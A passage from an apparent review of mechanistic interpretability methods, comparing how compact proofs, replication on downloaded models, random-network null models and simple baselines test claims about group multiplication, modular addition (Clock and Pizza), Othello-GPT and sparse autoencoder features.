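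The effects differ in size, partly because Wu and colleagues trained their networks for less time, but they all go in the same direction. Passing these tests is therefore weak evidence for the coset account.

Some of the interventions could hardly have turned out differently. Exchanging the weights for the two inputs should ruin almost any algorithm for S5, because the order of multiplication matters there. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value seemed to be stronger evidence, because it reduced the loss on S5 from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Stander and colleagues considered this a strange property that the matrix account does not predict, but the new account explains it too. The ReLU of a number is half the number plus half its absolute value. The first halves cancel when the network adds up its neurons, so switching to the absolute value doubles the useful part of the signal and makes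 the network more confident. The loss also fell for addition modulo 53, from 0.071 to 0.0045.

A defender of the coset account could answer that the comparison assumes a strict definition of a coset. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports "approximate cosets" in networks trained on modular addition, so a looser version of the account might apply even where exact cosets are unavailable. The interventions still would not be evidence for the original version, which requires exact cosets.

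### How much a guarantee proves

A high guarantee is more informative than a low one. If a network is guaranteed to be at least 95% accurate, anyone can confirm this by rerunning the program, regardless of who wrote it or what they hoped to find. A guarantee of 0% shows only that one proof failed, and someone else might find a better proof from the same explanation.

Wu and colleagues say this themselves, and one of their results illustrates it. When they tried to prove an upper limit on loss instead of a lower limit on accuracy, they got no meaningful result, even for networks that their account explains well. If such a guarantee were a fair test of an explanation, their account would have passed on accuracy and failed on loss for the same networks.

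Translating an explanation into a proof is also an informal step. Stander and colleagues had described their coset account in prose, with examples, and Wu and colleagues had to decide what it implied about weights it does not discuss. Wu and colleagues concede that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary. They had also proposed a rival account, and knew its details far better. There is no sign that they treated the coset account unfairly, and to help it they trained networks without a bias. Still, the 0% would be more convincing if Stander and colleagues had written the coset proof, or had approved the translation before anyone ran it.

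Even a proof that guarantees high accuracy leaves some room for rival descriptions. It shows that a network close to the idealised one must be accurate. Because it measures closeness partly by comparing weights, it establishes more than agreement on outputs. But the proof works under more than one description of the idealised network. For example, the same neuron can be said to rule out a coset or to compare two points along a direction.

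The choice of what to prove also matters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend compact proofs for evaluating any explanation of a network's mechanism, because a more accurate explanation gives a stronger guarantee and a simpler one gives a shorter proof. Researchers can measure a proof's length by counting a program's operations, which avoids some arguments over how to measure simplicity. They must still decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter proof. In the experiments by Gross and colleagues, someone who wanted a guarantee of at least 90% would have preferred the proof that uses less of the explanation. Jaburi also co-wrote the S5 study, so the recommendation is not independent.

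### Larger networks

The S5 networks have 128 hidden neurons and 14,400 possible inputs, so Wu and colleagues could check the true accuracy in about two seconds. Their account fits a smaller share of the networks trained on other groups. It failed to fit 48% of those trained on S4 and 78% of those trained on A5, the 60 rearrangements of five objects that consist of an even number of swaps. In both groups, this was usually because some pairs of points had no neuron.

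Adding layers creates a different difficulty. Gross and colleagues found that small errors multiply when a proof has to allow for the worst case of each one. In their transformers, four matrices together determine how much attention each number gets. Replacing the combined result with a simple approximation caused only a small error. When they approximated each matrix separately, which would have made the proof shorter, the worst-case error became orders of magnitude larger than the actual one and the guarantee became worthless. In a real network these errors largely cancel, but a proof can use this only if someone can explain why. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation. Ladner and Althoff's proofs about GPT-2 have a similar limit, since they cover only one layer at a time.

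Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of how errors typically combine. This might make the method practical for larger networks, but the estimates would depend on assumptions about which errors are independent. Two teams could disagree about those assumptions, whereas neither can dispute a worst-case guarantee.

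## Does replication on the same trained models settle a dispute?

Proofs are still impractical for large networks, so researchers who doubt an interpretation more often repeat the work behind it. A trained network is a file of numbers, so anyone who downloads the file can study the exact network the original team studied.

### What each kind of replication can refute

"Replication" covers several activities, and they test different claims.

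| What the second team does | Claim that a conflicting result would refute |
|---|---|
| Reruns the original code on the original network | The procedure gives the reported numbers |
| Analyses the original network in a new way | This network works as the interpretation says |
| Trains new networks from other random starting weights | This kind of training regularly produces the mechanism |
| Studies a different design of network, or a related task | The mechanism is general |

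Rerunning the code mostly catches mistakes. It did not settle the dispute over subspace patching, where both groups got almost the same accuracies.

A team has to study a particular network to refute an account of it. Newly trained networks are a poor substitute because they may have learned something different. Stander and colleagues failed to find representation matrices in S5 networks that they had trained themselves, so their result is stronger evidence about what such networks usually learn than about the network that Chughtai and colleagues analysed.

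A dispute about modular addition shows how much the kind of replication matters. It began when a second team trained new networks, and it changed when a third team downloaded the second team's models.

### The Clock account

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised these pairs and learned to answer the others only much later in training.

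On their account, the trained network places the numbers around a circle and adds angles, much as people add hours on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, so the answer is 1. The network does the same with w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency:

1. It looks up the cosine and sine of wa and of wb.
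2. It multiplies these to get the cosine and sine of w(a + b), for instance through cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. It scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

With a single circle, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and only the right answer scores well on all of them.

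The evidence was unusually thorough. The weights that turn the MLP's activations into scores consisted almost entirely of waves at these five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues fitted the formula in step 3 to the network's scores, it explained 95% of their variance. Replacing the scores with the fitted values lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Ablating the five frequencies left the network performing no better than chance, while ablating all the others slightly improved its performance. Results were broadly consistent when the researchers varied the number of layers, the share of pairs used in training and the modulus.

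### The Pizza account

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm Clock and asked whether similar networks always learn it. They trained networks to add modulo 59 and compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention they fixed at a constant value. Fixing the attention matters because step 2 needs multiplication, and constant attention can only add. Ordinary attention can multiply because its weights depend on the input.

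Both networks placed the numbers on circles. Zhong and colleagues argued that the network with constant attention then averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum have averages on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network can compute the answer by finding the line closest to the pair's average. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

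Two complications remain. The line's angle is half the angle of the sum, and the average can fall on either side of the centre. Absolute values deal with both, because |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t, which doubles the angle and ignores the side. ReLU neurons can compute absolute values easily. The score for candidate c is then approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the Clock formula with an extra factor that depends on the difference between the inputs. The table below shows the effect on a 12-hour clock, giving the score of the right answer for four sums that all equal 2.

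| Sum | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 + 8 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 5 + 9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 + 10 | 1 | 0 |

The last score is 0 because 4 and 10 are opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the circle. The average of 1 and 7 is also the centre, although their sum is different, so the network can't determine the sum from that point. As in the Clock, several circles help. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the network with constant attention, it got 32.8% of the pairs right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, and the ordinary transformer got 100%. The network with constant attention had also formed three circles that each turn twice as fast as one of the originals. Numbers that are opposite on an original circle land in the same place on the faster one, so the faster circle works best for the pairs on which the original fails. With all six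 circles, accuracy was 100%.

The extra factor let Zhong and colleagues tell the algorithms apart. They defined "distance irrelevance" as the average spread of the right answer's score among pairs with the same difference, divided by its spread over all pairs. If the score depends mainly on the difference, as in the Pizza, the ratio is close to 0. They also measured whether small changes to the two input points affect a score in the same way. In the Clock they generally don't, because the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is.

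| Measure | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Symmetry between the two inputs | 99.37% | 33.36% |

The symmetry is weaker evidence for the Pizza than it appears, because a network that can only add its two inputs before processing them will almost inevitably treat them alike. Zhong and colleagues therefore used symmetry to rule out the Clock, and identified the Pizza by the dependence on the difference between the inputs. Their most direct evidence came from isolating single circles in the network with constant attention, where the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

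### Why two algorithms seemed to refute universality

None of this contradicted Nanda and colleagues' account of their own network. Zhong and colleagues had trained different networks, and they agreed that the ordinary transformer used the Clock. But they challenged universality, the hypothesis that similar networks trained on similar data learn similar mechanisms. This hypothesis matters to interpretability researchers because, if it is false, they may learn nothing about the next network from an explanation that took months to find.

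Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with attention part-way between constant and ordinary. As the setting moved towards ordinary attention, the learned algorithm changed rather abruptly from Pizza to Clock. In wider networks, the change came closer to ordinary attention, presumably because the linear layers could do more of the computation. Some networks seemed to use one algorithm on some circles and the other on the rest.

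Many networks fit neither description. Among the one-layer transformers that solved the task perfectly, only 34% had embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for each input) that passed a strict test for circles. In deeper networks the share was between 6% and 12%. The test examines the directions in which the embeddings vary most, and a network can fail it simply because one of those directions mixes two frequencies. The low pass rates are therefore not necessarily stronger evidence against universality than the Pizza, although they may look it. Some of the failing embeddings traced looping curves like those such mixtures produce. Others formed something closer to a straight line, which Zhong and colleagues did not explain.

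### One algorithm at a higher level

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* tried to defend universality by describing both algorithms more abstractly. It starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which says that some numbers can be recovered from their remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and only 10 is in both sets.

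A neuron that responds to a wave can pick out such a set. With modulus 66 and frequency 11, the wave repeats every six numbers, so the neuron responds identically to all numbers with the same remainder after division by 6. These numbers form a coset. With modulus 67, which is prime, no two numbers are exactly equivalent, but the neuron still responds strongly to a group of numbers close together on its wave. The paper calls this group an approximate coset and claims that all the networks combine a few frequencies whose approximate cosets overlap at the right answer.

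The theory makes some testable predictions. About log n frequencies should be enough for modulus n, and the number of frequencies in trained networks grew roughly logarithmically. With modulus 66, the networks tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets. The researchers also replaced the inputs to first-layer neurons with fitted waves, and networks trained under a wide range of settings kept their perfect accuracy.

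The Clock and the Pizza no longer conflict at this level of description. The paper compares them to two programs that run the same search but store their data differently, though it still calls the underlying circuits "very different". It does unify the two accounts, but partly by leaving out the detail that separated them. The abstract algorithm requires neurons to respond to approximate cosets that contain the answer, but it doesn't predict whether 4 + 10 should get a lower score than 1 + 1.

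### The same disc in both downloaded models

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) made a much stronger claim, that the Clock and the Pizza are not different circuits. They downloaded a Clock model and a Pizza model that Zhong and colleagues had published, so their result applies directly to those networks and does not depend on what a new training run might produce.

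They looked at the first layer after attention, where the two accounts should differ most. In each model, they recorded the input, before the ReLU, to all the neurons tuned to one frequency, for all 3,481 pairs of numbers. If attention had already added the angles, as in the Clock, pairs with the same sum should land on the same point of a circle. If attention had only added the two points, as in the Pizza, the pairs should fill a disc.

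Both models showed a disc. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in each, and the two plots looked nearly identical. A network that added the embeddings before doing anything else also produced a disc. In a network that kept the embeddings side by side, the pairs formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Describing its neurons took four dimensions, each with about a quarter of the variance.

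Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model of a neuron. Its input is

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where the phases φ and ψ set which values of a and b it responds to most. If the phases are equal in every neuron, the inputs can be reduced to the two coordinates cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb). These are twice the coordinates of the Pizza average. If the phases vary independently, a and b keep their separate circles, and the result is a torus.

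To check that the downloaded models were typical, the team trained hundreds of networks and compared where each neuron responded most strongly. By a standard measure of distance between distributions, networks with ordinary attention and those with constant attention were about 0.02 to 0.03 apart. Both were about 0.17 to 0.21 from the networks that keep the embeddings side by side.

### Does a shared shape mean a shared algorithm?

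The disc is good evidence against a strict version of the Clock, in which attention finishes adding the angles before the first MLP layer. It is weaker evidence that the two models run the same algorithm.

The two kinds of model still produce different outputs. If both passed the same disc through the same later steps, the score of the right answer should depend on the difference between the inputs equally in both models. Zhong and colleagues had measured 0.17 for one kind and 0.85 for the other, and a new description of the first layer does not remove that gap. Something outside the disc or later in the network must cause it.

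Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that in their ordinary transformers, a few neurons also contain a term that depends on a + b alone, as the Clock predicts, and they describe attention as a weak source of non-linearity. The Clock may therefore be present as a small contribution on top of a mostly Pizza-like first layer. Their statistics also leave room for a difference between networks with ordinary and constant attention. The distance between the two on the symmetry measure was 0.775, which they call very strong in an appendix but small in the main text. They also conclude in that appendix that both kinds of transformer are far from vector addition, which is hard to reconcile with their main claim that both learn the vector-addition disc. But the two kinds of network overlapped substantially on both of Zhong and colleagues' measures, so these measures do not separate networks as cleanly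 as the original pair of examples suggested.

A theorem in the paper rules out the Clock only under the simple model of a neuron given above. That model adds a wave in a to a wave in b and contains no products, so assuming it already excludes the Clock. The case against the Clock therefore rests on how well the model fits trained networks. The fit is very good in the first layer, but less than 1% of the variance can still affect the output, because variance measures how much an activation changes, not how much later layers use it.

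Some of the apparent conflict with Nanda and colleagues may come from where each team measured. Nanda and colleagues found that formulas including products of waves in a and b described most neurons well. The later papers fitted the neurons' inputs before the ReLU. Applying a ReLU to a sum of two waves creates such products, so both descriptions could be accurate for the same neuron.

The teams also disagree about what makes two algorithms the same. Zhong and colleagues define the Pizza by its pattern of scores, and say explicitly that the circuit producing them is not part of the definition. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compare the shapes of internal representations. If a model has a disc in its first layer but its scores don't depend on the difference between the inputs, it is a Pizza by Moisescu-Pareja's standard but not by Zhong's.

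A researcher could narrow this down by removing everything except the disc from the first-layer inputs of the downloaded Clock model and measuring the scores again. If the scores still hardly depended on the difference between the inputs, the later steps must be removing that dependence, and the first layer would be the same in both models. If the scores began to look like the Pizza model's, the removed part of the inputs would be what makes the model a Clock. The earlier replacement of neurons with fitted waves came close to this test, but it measured accuracy, which is perfect under either algorithm.

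The two papers that defend universality are not independent. All five people who wrote *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* also co-wrote the later paper, which has seven authors and uses the earlier paper's model of a neuron. Confirmation from another group would be stronger evidence than the agreement between these two papers.

Other researchers have mostly treated the question as open or written as if it had never arisen. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) jointly credits Nanda's and Zhong's teams with discovering that networks place numbers on circles, then asks how a trained network uses those circles to add. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, give the modular addition circuit as a well-understood example and describe it as adding angles.

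### A board game and a change of labels

Reanalysis led to a cleaner result for Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained probes to read the colour of the piece on each square from the network's activations. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, and non-linear probes only 1.7%. When they changed the activations so that a probe's output showed a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to match that board. They concluded that the network represents the board non-linearly.

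Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network with different labels. They labeled each piece by whether it belonged to the player about to move, rather than by whether it was black or white. With these labels, linear probes predicted the state of the board almost perfectly.

The labels matter because a piece's colour is the XOR of two facts. The piece is white if exactly one of these statements is true: it belongs to the player about to move, or black is about to move. A linear probe cannot compute XOR, so it fails on colour even when ownership is easy to read. The original measurements were correct, but it was a mistake to infer a non-linear representation from a linear probe's failure on one property. Rerunning the original code would not have revealed that mistake.

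A later analysis, *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024), argues that the network works out the board state with many narrow rules, each covering particular squares and moves. This is compatible with a linear representation, because it concerns how the network computes the board state, not how it stores it. But it is evidence against treating the linear representation as a sign that the network learned the rules of the game in a compact, general form.

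### How often do circuits replicate?

In the disputes described so far, second teams usually reproduced the first team's measurements but disagreed about what they meant. These cases don't show how often findings replicate in general, because disputed findings are an unusual sample and researchers are less likely to write up a replication with unsurprising results.

Mahale's barely overlapping circuits for the indirect object task suggest that circuit discovery replicates less reliably. Queloz and Beckmann describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2026), who repeatedly searched GPT-2 for a small circuit that could perform a task by itself, penalising connections they had already used. In twenty searches, they found several circuits with little in common. This shows that more than one circuit can be sufficient for a task, so finding a different circuit is not enough to refute the first.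 Ordinary repetitions might disagree less, because the penalty steered each search away from earlier results.

Researchers should therefore say whether they claim only that certain connections can sustain the behaviour, or also that no others can, so that a replication could refute their claim. A second team should test the original circuit directly before searching for its own.

Replication on larger models has so far supported the general account of modular addition better than its details. Queloz and Beckmann report that several teams have found numbers represented on circles in large language models. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues (2026) traced ordinary sums and questions such as "What month is six months after August?" to the same 28 neurons in one MLP layer. The model converts the months to numbers, adds them on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and converts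 the total back to a month. Researchers had expected it to add months on a circle with twelve positions, where December would lead back to January.

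## Do comparisons with untrained networks and simple baselines settle a dispute?

A finding can replicate and still come from the method rather than the network. To check for this, researchers repeat the analysis on a null model, which is a comparison case that should lack the claimed mechanism, such as an untrained network. They also test whether a simple baseline does the same job as well as the method or better. Researchers have used both comparisons in the dispute over sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which many hoped would reveal the features that a network itself uses.

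### What a null model can rule out

How strongly a score supports a proposed mechanism depends on how often the same score would occur without that mechanism. Suppose features from a trained network score 0.85 on an interpretability measure. If features from untrained networks usually score about 0.55, learning could well explain the difference. If they usually score 0.84, the trained network's score provides almost no evidence of learning, although the features might still be real.

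A good null model removes the proposed mechanism and keeps as much else as possible. Randomizing a network's weights removes everything it learned but keeps its architecture and the text it processes. In the dispute over group multiplication, the networks that add modulo 53 served a similar purpose, because they solve their task even though the group has no useful cosets.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) made this kind of test well known. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that a classifier supposedly relied on. Some popular methods produced nearly the same map after the researchers randomised the classifier's weights, so those maps could not have depended much on what the classifier had learned. Critics objected that maps can stay similar for reasons other than a flaw in the method, because a random network preserves much of the structure in its input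 and some images contain only one object to highlight. The same objection applies to the tests of SAEs.

### Training and scoring a sparse autoencoder

Researchers usually train an SAE to rebuild the activations of a single layer. The SAE's encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of numbers, z₁ to zₘ, one for each feature in the SAE's dictionary. Most of these numbers are zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions, d₁ to dₘ, each multiplied by its number:

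x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b,

where b is a constant. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to reduce

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, which favours using few features at a time. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest numbers. The design relies on the superposition hypothesis, that networks store more features than they have neurons.

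Suppose the activation (2, 2) is common. An SAE with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild it exactly by setting both features to 2, at a penalty of 4λ. An SAE with the direction (1/√2, 1/√2) needs only one feature, set to 2.83, at a penalty of 2.83λ. Training therefore favours the diagonal direction, even if later layers read the two coordinates separately. The loss doesn't measure how the network uses its activations, so a low loss can't show that the network uses the SAE's features.

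SAEs often have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to examine, so researchers automate the scoring. A language model reads passages where a feature is strongly active and writes a short explanation, such as "words about economic development". A language model then uses the explanation to predict where else the feature is active. A high score means the explanation predicts the feature's activity, but it doesn't show that the feature has a role in the network's computation.

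### SAEs on networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three randomised versions of each. For the first version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. For the second, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings. The third was the model before any training.

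They also included a control that ought to fail. They gave the trained model a new random embedding every time a word appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation.

For each SAE, they sampled 100 features and had the language model Llama-3.1-70B explain them. In the main test, the model received passages with some words marked and had to judge from the explanation whether the feature was active on those words. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

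In the largest Pythia model, the interpretability scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap was wider in the smallest models, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers also found that the scores separated trained from random networks. The SAEs often reconstructed the activations of the trained and randomised versions about equally well. On Pythia-1b, even very small SAEs with much worse reconstructions got similar interpretability scores, so these scores are also a poor guide to an SAE's quality.

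The features help explain the overlap. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature in layer 12 was active on the word "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, training equipment and Asics shoes. A feature like this is easy to explain and predict, but it identifies a word without distinguishing its meanings.

Heap and colleagues measured this by checking how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers. In randomised models it was generally lower, and the features did not become more complex from layer to layer. Only the trained model had features that were active on many different words and still matched their explanations well. The comparison therefore found a difference due to training that was not visible in the average interpretability score.

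Heap and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the high scores in random networks. One is that text already has a sparse structure, which random layers preserve. If an activation is 3f₁ + 2f₂, multiplying it by any matrix W gives 3(Wf₁) + 2(Wf₂), which combines the same two features in new directions. An SAE may still be able to recover them.

The other explanation is that random layers create or amplify such structure. In a toy experiment, an SAE needed many more active features to describe random noise than to describe data built from sparse features. After both had passed through a random two-layer network, the difference was much smaller. Heap and colleagues found some support for each explanation and did not decide between them.

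They say explicitly that they are not claiming SAEs learn nothing more from trained networks than from random ones. They also accept that an SAE may faithfully describe a random network's simple computation. The "trainers" feature accurately describes a network in which that word has a consistent representation, but it isn't evidence that the network learned anything.

### Random directions and different seeds

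In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE rather than the network. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, Google's open language model with about two billion parameters, and on Llama-3-8B. In one baseline, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder, which determines when each feature is active. A third, less strict baseline let the decoder's directions change but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or above.

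| Measure | Baseline with random parts | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (share of variance explained) | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Matching single features to known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Full training gave a small advantage on three of the measures and none on the last, the only one that tests interventions. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these measures cannot establish that an SAE has found meaningful features. An experiment on artificial data supports this conclusion. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered at most 9% of the features the researchers built in.

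The baselines are only partly random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by about 37°, which is some way towards a real feature. Even when the decoder is frozen, the encoder still learns when to use each direction. The comparison therefore shows that an SAE can score well without freely learned directions, but not that it can do so without any learning.

Heap and colleagues tested whether high scores depend on what the language model has learned, while Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and tested whether the scores depend on the SAE's particular dictionary. An SAE's dictionary could reflect what the model has learned and still be only one of many that describe the model about equally well.

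Paulo and Belrose (2025) found direct evidence of such variety in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs on the same model and text, changing only the random seed that sets the SAE's starting weights. For an SAE with about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were shared across seeds. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that an SAE recovers the network's one true list of features. The other 70% aren't necessarily false, since two SAEs can divide the same activations differently.

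### Simple baselines for finding and steering concepts

If SAE features are real parts of a network's computation, researchers might expect to be able to control the network with them. In 2024, Anthropic amplified an SAE feature related to the Golden Gate Bridge, and its model Claude began to bring up the bridge in its answers. Changing activations to push a model's output towards a concept is called steering. The demonstration showed that steering with an SAE can work, but it included no comparison with simpler methods.

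Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *AxBench* for 500 concepts at each of four places in Gemma-2 models with two and nine billion parameters. This is the same Wu who defended distributed alignment search. They tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text, with a score of 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect detection, and whether it could steer the model towards the concept. For steering, a language model gave each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1 + 1) = 1.2, and a single rating of 0 makes the overall score 0.

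| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method from the AxBench team | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

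Difference in means, a very simple method, beat SAEs at both tasks. It subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as a direction. Even counting words detected concepts about as well as the best-chosen SAE feature, although Wu and colleagues note that word counting exploits statistical quirks of machine-written text.

Every concept came from the label of an existing SAE feature. This helped the SAEs, because they always had a candidate feature. But an automated process wrote the labels, and it tends to describe individual words and miss abstract ideas. Most of the other methods learned from 144 labelled examples of each concept. When Wu and colleagues used those examples to choose the SAE feature, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so poor labels explain much of the SAEs' weakness at detection. Steering did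 not improve, which they regard as evidence that a feature can detect a concept well without being a good way to steer the model.

### Does better feature selection change the result?

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) that the benchmark often tried to steer with the wrong kind of feature. Some features mainly respond to the input, others mainly affect the output, and few do both. For example, a feature in layer 8 of a Gemma model was active on words such as "primary". When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as it might after the word "primary". When they amplified a layer 22 feature that promoted the word "hair", the model produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

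To find output features, Arad and colleagues first identified the words a feature's direction should promote. They then amplified the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and measured whether those words became more likely. They discarded features that scored below a threshold and repeated the steering test on the nine-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
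| SAE, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, after the strictest filtering | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing their filtered scores with the scores Wu and colleagues reported. Compared with their own unfiltered scores, filtering improved the result by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, three quarters of the total gain appeared before filtering. They suggest that this happened because their sample of instructions differed, or because the language model used as a judge gives unstable ratings. Since repeating a test on this benchmark can more than double a method's score, the benchmark is a weak basis for ranking methods with similar scores.

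Filtering out SAE features also removes concepts from the SAE average, because each concept in the test is paired with one feature. The filtered SAE score therefore covers fewer, and probably easier, concepts than the scores for ReFT-r1 and LoRA. A fair comparison would score every method on only the concepts that remain.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, changed the labels instead. They matched SAE features to tags, such as "baseball", that people put on posts in Stack Exchange forums, and kept the 50 best matches after some further filtering. They tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. For several forums, SAE steering came close to the LoRA score from AxBench but still scored below prompting.

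Their result shows that some SAE features have the effects that good labels would predict. But AxBench tested whether a method can steer towards a concept that someone else has chosen, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen chose concepts for which the SAE had a well-matched feature. Prompting scored higher with their labels than in AxBench, which suggests that the new concepts were easier for any method. They also found that the judge sometimes gave a concept rating of 0 to text that clearly matched the label.

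The two replies disagree about why SAEs did better. Jørgensen and Hansen borrowed a filter from Arad and colleagues that is based on a feature's effect on the output, but performance fell only modestly when they left it out. Better labels and matching seem to have mattered more in their experiments. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) supports the point that selection is difficult. It reports that steering with more of the top-ranked features did not consistently improve the result under any of the selection methods it tested, because features with weak or opposite effects cancelled out some of the gains.

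### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, published its own negative results on SAEs and announced that it would give them lower priority. In its main test, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, ordinary linear probes on the activations outperformed probes that used SAE features.

Researchers who replied disagreed mainly about what SAEs were for. Those who had hoped for a complete and accurate inventory of a model's features had to lower their expectations considerably. Others had used SAEs as statisticians use clustering, to get a rough first picture and suggest hypotheses. They could accept that a supervised method usually works better once the researcher knows what to look for.

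Defenders of SAEs also had in mind a use that a comparison with supervised probes would miss. Suppose a classifier predicts people's professions from their biographies and has come to rely on gender. A researcher can look for SAE features related to gender and switch them off, even without data that separate gender from profession, which a supervised probe for gender would need. However, a simple method that deletes words from the text also works well here, so the example doesn't yet demonstrate a practical advantage for SAEs.

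### A poor tool or a false description?

The steering results do not show that the labels on SAE features are false, because a feature can accurately track a property of the input and still have little effect on the output. Similarly, linear probes in AxBench detected concepts almost as well as any other method but were worse than SAEs at steering. Successful steering does not show that a label is correct either, because a direction can steer a model through a pathway that is dormant in normal operation, as the dispute over subspace patching showed.

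Prompting is an even less relevant comparison for claims about mechanisms, because it changes the model's input and involves no hypothesis about which internal features the model uses. Its high score matters to someone who wants to control a model, but that score would be just as high if every SAE feature were real.

The comparisons did settle some narrower questions. Prompting steers the Gemma models tested better than SAEs do, and both papers that defend SAEs report the same result. A high average interpretability score is also no longer enough to show that an SAE has captured something the network learned, because SAEs trained on random networks can score about as well.

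It is still unclear whether SAE features are the network's own. Answering that now requires testing whether a feature disappears when the weights are random, whether it recurs across seeds, and whether changing it has the effect expected from its label. Recurrence alone would not be enough, since features that only identify common words might recur even in SAEs trained on a random network. Researchers who disagree about a particular feature need to run these tests on that feature, because the averages in these studies can hide features that appear only after training.

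## Can methods be tested on networks whose mechanism is known?

Researchers can test a method on an untrained network, where the claimed mechanism is absent. They can also build a mechanism into a network and check whether the method finds it. Korznikov and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on artificial data.

Testing methods on networks whose mechanism is known shows how often each method gives the right answer. This is useful when rival teams rely on different methods, but it cannot settle what a disputed network computes.

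### Compiling a program into a network

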